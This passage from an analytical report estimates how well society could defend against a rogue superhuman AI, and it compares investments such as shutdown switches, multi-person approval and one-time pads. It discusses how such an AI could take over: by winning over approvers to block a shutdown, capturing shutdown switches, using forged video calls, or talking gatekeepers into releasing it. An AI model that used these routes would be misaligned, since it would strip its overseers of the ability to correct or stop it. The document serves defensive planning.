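People often overestimate society's chances by considering only one attack. At tier 2, without a timely response, the most dangerous single route is through people, with a 30% chance of success. Considering only that route would give society a 70% chance, compared with 33% for all five routes together. People can also underestimate society's chances by considering only one way it could be saved, such as an emergency shutdown, and assuming that society loses if that fails.

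A list of ways to lose will miss some, so it underestimates the danger, and a list of ways to survive overestimates it for the same reason. Leonard Dung, in *Estimating the Probability of AI Existential Catastrophe*, recommends using the two results as limits. Leaving out the "other" row raises the central estimate to 64%, which is an upper limit if the remaining inputs are right. Counting only the cases where a timely response works gives a lower limit of 24%. Dung would object to including the "other" row, because he thinks nobody can estimate the probability of scenarios they have not imagined. That is a fair criticism of the row's figures, but omitting the row amounts to setting that probability to zero, which would be a worse guess.

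Treating past human attackers as the reference class, meaning the group of similar cases that supplies the starting estimate, makes society look too safe. Suppose a forecaster counts 50 human attempts to seize power over several countries, none of them permanently successful. A common rule adds one success and one failure to the record, which gives the next attempt a chance of 1 in 52, or about 2%. But none of those attackers could run hundreds of thousands of copies of themselves. If there is a 30% chance that this makes the record irrelevant, and the AI would then succeed half the time, the estimate becomes

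0.7 × 2% + 0.3 × 50% ≈ 16%

Most of that 16% comes from the possibility that the record of human cases doesn't apply, so collecting more cases would hardly improve the estimate.

A grid makes it easier to find defences that seem independent but could fail from the same cause. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* compares seven techniques for making AI safe with seven ways they can fail and looks for overlaps. A forecaster can do the same with society's defences, listing detection, decision, containment and the protection of each route in the rows, and possible shared causes of failure in the columns. A telephone failure, for example, would delay both the ministers who order a shutdown and the engineers who carry it out.

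The ranges people estimate are usually too narrow. When Marc Alpert and Howard Raiffa asked people for ranges that should have missed the true value only 2% of the time, the ranges missed it more than 40% of the time. An average can also hide how widely the possibilities vary. Bates argues in *Dissolving AI Risk* that averages mislead when the conditional probabilities are uncertain by several orders of magnitude. The tier 3 estimate, for example, runs from 0.4% to 15% even before accounting for uncertainty about how the routes are correlated. The three tier estimates with their ranges are therefore more informative than the 61%.

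Winning once also doesn't make a society safe. Lifland, in *Eli's review of "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*, objects that Carlsmith uses his chain of premises to estimate whether people avoid a catastrophe, when they need to reach a state where one is extremely unlikely. If a society faced one attack from each tier in turn and learned nothing between attacks, it would survive all three only about 1% of the time.

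### Questions that resolve within a year

Nobody can check an estimate of a 61% chance of defeating a superhuman AI until it is too late to be useful. Forecasters can instead ask smaller questions whose answers would change one of the inputs to that estimate. Each question needs a deadline, a source that will settle it and wording that leaves little room for argument. For example, the Forecasting Research Institute asked when a government would restrict the initial public release of an AI system on safety grounds. The US government issued its June order against Anthropic's models two days after the survey closed. The order did not count because the models were already public.

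Here are three examples for 2027:

- Of the first ten cases made public in 2027 in which an AI agent broke into another organisation's systems without orders, will the victims have discovered at least five before anyone outside told them? Statements by victims, developers or governments settle each case. Cases where nobody says who made the discovery do not count, and the question is void if there are fewer than ten.
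- On 31 December 2027, will a law be in force in the United States, the United Kingdom or the European Union that lets a named official order a cloud company to stop running an AI model within 24 hours, without a court's prior approval? The published text of the law settles it, and the law counts whether or not it covers unreleased models.
- By 31 December 2027, will the UK's AI Security Institute have reported that an AI model took full control of a simulated company network in at least half of ten or more runs, while a human security team was free to respond? The institute's own report settles it.

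A yes to the first question would shorten the estimated time to notice the AI, and a yes to the second would shorten the estimated time to decide. The third question addresses the main weakness of the Zero Energy test, which is that it had no security team.

Forecasters should decide in advance how far each answer would move them. The 25% estimate for networks at tier 2 could be an even mixture of two views, one in which networks are fragile and the chance of harm is 40%, and one in which they are robust and it is 10%. Suppose a yes to the third question has a 70% chance if networks are fragile and a 30% chance if they are robust. After a yes, the fragile view has a probability of 70%, and the estimate becomes

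0.7 × 40% + 0.3 × 10% = 31%

If the answer is no, it becomes 19%. Depending on the answer, the tier 2 chance of a successful defence would be 36% or 40%, instead of 38%. One answer changes the estimate little, so forecasters would need several questions on each input. Questions about tier 3 are the hardest to write, because no system in 2027 is likely to show what a tier 3 AI could do.

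## Which investments would change the estimate

A protective measure raises the chance of a successful defence only if it changes one of the inputs to the estimate. Running each proposal through the calculation that gave 61% makes it possible to compare measures as different as a hand-operated pump and a law on cloud computing.

### How to judge a measure

Anyone assessing a proposal has five questions to answer:

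- Which input does it change?
- By how much?
- At which tiers?
- How soon will it work?
- What will it cost, including any new dangers?

A quick way to check an investment is to assume the input it improves is perfect and see how far the estimate rises. If governments decided instantly and nothing else changed, the central estimate would rise by 1.2 percentage points. A law or drill that only speeds up decisions can't add more than that until the other stages improve.

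At tier 1, halving the chance of irrecoverable harm through computer networks raises P(defence) more than halving the time to decide. Cutting the average decision time from 14 days to 7 raises the chance of deciding in time from 86% to 93%, which raises r, the chance of an effective response, from 39% to 42%. P(defence) is 0.93 with an effective response and 0.75 without one, so it rises by 0.03 × (0.93 − 0.75), or about half a percentage point. Halving the chance of irrecoverable harm through networks, both with and without a timely response, adds 2.2 points.

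| Change | Tier 1 | Tier 2 | Tier 3 | Weighted |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Halve the time to decide | +0.5 | +0.7 | +0.1 | +0.5 |
| Halve the network route | +2.2 | +5.2 | +1.5 | +3.0 |

Safer networks help more because they matter in every contest, while a faster decision matters only if someone has noticed the AI and engineers can still contain it. But safer networks may help less per dollar. Suppose faster decisions cost $100 million a year and the network improvement costs $10 billion. Faster decisions then add about 5 points per billion dollars, and safer networks add 0.3. A government with little money should start with faster decisions, but the gains there will soon run out.

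Delay matters as well, because a measure that is finished after the attack is worthless. If attacks are equally likely to begin at any time and the average wait is W years, a measure that takes T years is ready in time with probability

e^(−T/W)

If the average wait is five years, a one-year project has an 82% chance of being ready in time, compared with 14% for a ten-year project.

### Seven candidates

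The effects and delays below are guesses, and the effects apply only at tiers 1 and 2. The gains are in percentage points of the weighted estimate, and the last column assumes an average wait of five years.

| Measure | Assumed effect | Gain if ready | Years needed | Gain after delay |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reporting by computing providers | Time to notice falls by a third | 1.1 | 2 | 0.7 |
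| Shutdown switches and rehearsed plans | Times to decide and contain halve | 1.4 | 1 | 1.1 |
| Manual backups for power and water | Network route falls by a third | 1.9 | 3 | 1.0 |
| Rewritten or verified software | Network route halves | 2.8 | 10 | 0.4 |
| DNA screening, respirators, clean air | Pathogen route halves | 1.7 | 3 | 0.9 |
| Food and grid reserves | Network, force and pathogen routes fall by a tenth | 1.2 | 4 | 0.5 |
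| Several people to approve dangerous actions | Route through people falls by a quarter | 1.9 | 1 | 1.5 |

If all seven measures were ready, the weighted estimate would rise from 61% to 71%. The estimate for tier 1 would rise from 82% to 90% and for tier 2 from 38% to 57%, while tier 3 would stay at 3%. For comparison, ruling out a tier 3 attack would add about six points to the weighted estimate with none of these measures in place.

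**Reporting duties.** An October 2023 order by President Biden required companies to report any computing cluster in a single data centre that could perform more than 10^20 operations per second. President Trump revoked it in January 2025. The baseline adversary's 30,000 chips perform about 3 × 10^19 operations per second, so they would have stayed below the threshold even in one building. A reporting rule meant to detect a rogue AI would have to cover unusual customers as well as large sites. The US Commerce Department has proposed making cloud companies verify the identity of foreign customers, but an AI could avoid this check by paying an American to rent the machines.

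**Shutdown equipment and drills.** Data centre operators find it difficult to pick out one customer's misbehaving AI. In *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, RAND's Brian Jackson (2026) therefore recommends equipment that lets operators stop one system without shutting down the whole data centre. This would make a shutdown less disruptive, so officials would hesitate less before ordering one. Rehearsals reveal other delays. In the European exercises described in *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026), governments had to rely on whatever the developer chose to tell them, and international negotiations were too slow. A drill could be based on Gruetzemacher's classes of shutdown.

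**Manual backups.** Jackson wants power and water companies to keep older or manual ways of working in case their AI becomes untrustworthy, and accepts that this costs money. Companies have a reason not to pay, because one company's spending may do little to reduce the overall risk. If a utility has 20 suppliers and an AI has a 5% chance of getting in through each, its overall chance is 64%, and making one supplier perfectly secure lowers this only to 62%. Congress provided $1 billion in grants for state and local cybersecurity over four years, ending in 2025. CSIS's *Red Kraken* says a bill called the PILLAR Act would extend the grants to 2035. Grants help with the weakest suppliers, but they mostly fund computer security rather than pumps that staff can work by hand.

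**Software.** Engineers can prove mathematically that a program does what its specification requires. The proof for seL4, an operating-system core of about 8,700 lines, took roughly 20 person-years. At that rate, the 40 million lines of Linux would take about 92,000 person-years. A cheaper DARPA programme develops tools to translate old code into a language that rules out many memory errors.

AI could shorten this work greatly. *AI-Driven Strategic Transformation* argues that once AI makes rapid implementation possible, the most valuable preparation is to have worked out the concepts and plans. If AI cut the software project from ten years to three, the project's gain after delay would rise from 0.4 to 1.6 points, the highest in the table. But defenders would have to trust the AI that wrote the code, or check its proofs with a program they trust.

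**Biological defences.** Companies that make DNA to order can check each order against a list of dangerous sequences. An American rule tied this screening to federal research money, but in May 2025 the president ordered officials to replace the rule within 90 days, and they missed the deadline. Screening also needs constant updating. In October 2025 Microsoft researchers reported that existing screening software had missed some toxins redesigned by AI, and that a patched version caught about 97% of the most worrying designs, leaving about 3% that a tier 2 AI could look for.

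Reusable respirators for 20 million essential workers would cost $600 million at $30 each. By comparison, the United States has recently spent roughly $980 million a year on its whole medical stockpile. Lamps that emit far-ultraviolet light can disinfect air while people are in the room. In a 2022 test, they cut airborne bacteria in a room-sized chamber by 98%. Installing the lamps in power stations and control rooms first would protect the workers the other institutions depend on most.

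Reserves give repair crews and governments more time to recover from an attack, though they don't stop one. Norway closed its emergency grain stores in 2003, but in 2024 it signed contracts to store 30,000 tonnes, about 5 kilograms per person or nine days' food. Spare transformers would help more against an attack on the power grid, because new ones take so long to arrive.

Most of these measures would be useful even if no AI ever attacked. Respirators help in a natural pandemic, and spare transformers after a storm. RAND's *Planning and Preparedness* calls these "no regret" investments and says that societies have to develop crisis tools long before they need them. Jackson also argues on commercial grounds that a country that adopts AI later but suffers less damage from it could overtake one that adopted it first. This argument may persuade ministers who regard a rogue AI as science fiction.

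### What governments are paying for

The American body closest to the problem is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests advanced models for the Commerce Department. It received $10 million in fiscal 2026, the same as in each of the two previous years, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. A bill that the House science committee approved would provide $20 million a year. Its sponsor, Jay Obernolte, thinks CAISI needs closer to $100 million. The Institute for Progress, a think tank, estimates on its website that CAISI needs at least $84 million.

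*Prepared, Not Paralyzed* (2025), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), another think tank, gives the most detailed budget. The proposed total is $59.2 million a year, with $34.2 million for 100 staff, $20 million for contracts, grants and travel, and $5 million for computing. Even the highest of these estimates is small compared with other security spending.

| Item | Amount | Status |
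| --- | --- | --- |
| CAISI | $10 million | Fiscal 2026 |
| Treasury's cybersecurity account | $59 million | Senate proposal for 2027, same as 2026 |
| Export-control bureau | $414 million | Senate proposal for 2027 |
| Cyber agency CISA | cut of $707 million | White House request for 2027 |
| Military counter-drone task force | $2 billion | Senate proposal for 2027 |
| Golden Dome missile defence | $9.4 billion | Senate proposal for 2027 |

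The Treasury figure comes from MeriTalk's *Senate Appropriators Back $5M in TMF Funding, Match House Proposal*, and the two military figures come from MeriTalk's *Senate Panel Seeks to Shift Nearly $69B in Defense Funding*. The export-control figure is in Senate Appropriations Committee Republicans' *Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies, 2027*. FedScoop's *White House sets $75.7B topline IT budget for fiscal 2027* reports the CISA cut and a fall in civilian agencies' cybersecurity spending from about $12.5 billion to $12.2 billion. All the 2027 figures are proposals. Congress had passed none of its regular spending bills when the fiscal year began on 1 October, according to The Vanguard USA's *Senate MilCon Bill Funds Full $28.6B Construction Request* (2026).

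The comparison shows that governments are spending most on the force route. Halving the risk from that route at every tier would add 1.3 points to the estimate, less than half as much as halving the risk from the network route, where the White House wants to spend less. The comparison doesn't show that the money is wasted, because governments buy missile defences to protect themselves from other states.

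### Safeguards that rest on mathematics and physics

All the measures above work best against an AI that is not much cleverer than its opponents. Vermeer and Heitzenrater, researchers at RAND, propose starting from limits that hold for any intelligence. Security engineers build systems from primitives, which are basic mathematical or physical facts. They combine these into protocols, add practices that people can follow, and test the result against a threat model, a precise list of what the attacker can do. Vermeer and Heitzenrater suggest treating a superintelligence as one more threat model.

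In their example, Alice wants to send Bob a message that an AI called AIvan wants to read. Alice and Bob add defences as they assume AIvan is more and more capable. They take their keys offline so that AIvan can't steal them over a network. They put their equipment inside a Faraday cage, a metal enclosure that blocks radio signals. They switch to post-quantum algorithms, codes designed to withstand quantum computers. Finally, in case AIvan has discovered new physics, they use a one-time pad.

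A one-time pad is a random key as long as the message, which Alice and Bob share in advance and use only once. Suppose AIvan intercepts six scrambled letters. One possible key turns them into ATTACK, another turns them into DEFEND, and every other six-letter message has its own key. All the keys are equally likely, so AIvan can learn nothing from the scrambled letters except the length of the message, no matter how intelligent AIvan is.

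The pad stops AIvan from reading a message but not from altering it. If AIvan correctly guesses that the message is ATTACK, it can change the scrambled letters so that Bob reads DEFEND, without knowing the key in advance. Armies would therefore need a separate way to check that an order is genuine. They would also have to deliver the keys by hand.

AIvan could also avoid the mathematics by persuading Bob to hand over the key. Vermeer and Heitzenrater argue that persuasion is uncertain and risks exposing the AI, and that systems can require several people to act together. One method splits a secret into five shares, so that any three holders can reconstruct it but two learn nothing. The right number of approvers depends on whether the AI is trying to force an action or block one. The table assumes that the AI's success with one approver doesn't affect its chances with the others.

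| Rule and the AI's aim | 10% chance per person | 40% | 90% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All three must approve: AI forces the action | 0.1% | 6% | 73% |
| All three must approve: AI blocks the action | 27% | 78% | 99.9% |
| Any three of five: AI forces or blocks it | 0.9% | 32% | 99% |

Requiring everyone's approval suits actions that an AI might want, such as opening a dam or releasing a weapon. It is a poor rule for an emergency shutdown, because the AI would need to win over only one person to block the shutdown. The figures are also too low if one forged video call could fool all the approvers at once.

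### The reply, tier by tier

Critics of the RAND proposal reply that ordinary people have already beaten most of these safeguards. Stuxnet crossed an air gap, and someone inside a Faraday cage can carry a secret out of it. Bandwidth limits may not help either, since an AI may need to send very little. They add that engineers would have to keep re-examining each safeguard, which could take years, too long if the AI is improving rapidly. Even so, they welcome the emphasis on several approvers. In role-playing experiments, Yudkowsky played a confined AI and talked some of his gatekeepers into releasing him, but others refused.

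Safeguards that are sound in principle have failed in practice, as the critics argue. In 1942 Soviet clerks printed some pages of their one-time pads twice, and American codebreakers later read parts of about 3,000 messages. The mathematics was sound, but it applied only if no page was reused. Each such failure also needed particular circumstances, however, and Stuxnet took skilled teams a long time to prepare. These examples are consistent with RAND's modest claim that good safeguards delay an attacker and make detection more likely.

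The proposal looks good at tier 1, because procedures that usually stop human spies should usually stop the AI too. The difficulty is that so many places need them. A government could protect its nuclear command and a few hundred control rooms within a year or two, but not every chemical plant and connected car.

A tier 2 AI would attack the procedures instead of the mathematics. If it had a 40% chance of getting each approver to agree, a rule requiring any three of five would fail almost a third of the time. The safeguards would still be worth having for a small number of critical systems, particularly if approvers had to meet in person and report every attempt to influence them. These measures would be most useful if they led someone to notice the AI sooner, because detection is the slowest stage of the response at this tier.

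At tier 3, the AI still couldn't read messages encrypted with a one-time pad, but it might not need to. Secure messages give a government little protection from a weapon its scientists don't understand. The critics make the same point about an AI that invents new science.

The critics also acknowledge that such safeguards, if they worked, would have an advantage over measures aimed at developers. They would protect a waterworks from any AI, including one that a criminal had downloaded or a developer in another country had failed to control.

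### Which measures governments are likely to adopt

*Legal and Policy Approaches to Mitigate Catastrophic Harms from AI* (Romanosky, Treyger and Alhajjar, 2026) reports a Delphi study, in which experts answered the same questions in three rounds and could revise their views between them. In January and February 2025, 24 American experts on AI technology and policy judged 11 kinds of legal and policy measure. They were unsure whether most were desirable or feasible, and they became more doubtful about feasibility over the three rounds.

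They thought the most promising measures were incentives to find and disclose risks, and voluntary safety standards. They ranked mandatory audits, mandatory standards and government restrictions on particular actors last. They also thought comprehensive federal action was unlikely within five to ten years.

The study is a reason not to assume that Congress will soon impose reporting duties or pass a shutdown law. But it was done more than a year before agents broke into Hugging Face, and a visible incident can change what is politically possible. It also concerned incentives for AI developers, so it gives no reason to doubt that a government could buy respirators or that a utility could train staff to open valves by hand.

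CNAS accepts that an American government committed to rapid AI development will resist heavy regulation, and concentrates on preparation. It wants officials to write plans for particular AI emergencies, specify who must be told about them, and rehearse with companies. CISA and its partners ran two such exercises in 2024. CSIS's *How the U.S. Can Survive a Large-Scale AI Cyberattack* also recommends exercises, partly because companies need to trust officials before a crisis.

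CNAS also proposes creating a board to investigate AI incidents, with full-time members and the power to demand documents. An earlier board for cyber incidents had part-time members, lacked that power, and completed only three major investigations. When it examined the Salt Typhoon break-ins at telephone companies, some companies became reluctant to share information. The Trump administration dismissed its members in early 2025. A stronger board would mostly help defend against later attacks, by identifying warnings that staff had missed.

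Frelinger and Mueller propose a "rideout" strategy for the transition to artificial general intelligence, drawing on the measures that stabilised the nuclear rivalry of the Cold War. The United States would make its AI industry resilient, prepare to counter rivals' AI-enabled weapons, and keep as many options open as possible, without racing to be first or trying to slow progress. This could lower the risk from a rogue AI indirectly, since a government that doesn't fear losing everything to a rival has less reason to release a dangerous system early. But the strategy is meant for rivalry between states, not for fighting a rogue AI.

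### When a protective measure makes things worse

Several of these measures give someone new power. A register of large computers lets a government see who is using them and for what, and emergency shutdown powers are open to the same abuses that critics fear from other emergency powers. An AI that stole the register would also know where to find all the hardware worth attacking.

A shutdown system is an even more attractive target, because an AI that seized it could switch off the defenders' machines. At tier 2, switches and rehearsed plans raise the chance of a successful defence from 38% to 40%. Suppose this chance drops to 10% whenever the AI captures the switches. The measure then does more harm than good if the AI captures them in more than about 7% of contests. This risk favours many local switches that staff operate by hand over one central switch that an official operates remotely.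 Local switches take longer to use, but an AI can't capture them all by stealing one password. Vermeer sees a similar danger in a hunter/killer AI, which could itself escape human control.

False confidence could do more harm than either. A government that had paid for all seven measures might feel safe enough to let companies build much stronger systems or give AI control of laboratories and factories. The measures raise the estimate to 71% only if tier 3 keeps its 10% weight. If that weight rose to 24% and the weights of the other two tiers shrank in proportion, the estimate would fall back to 61%.
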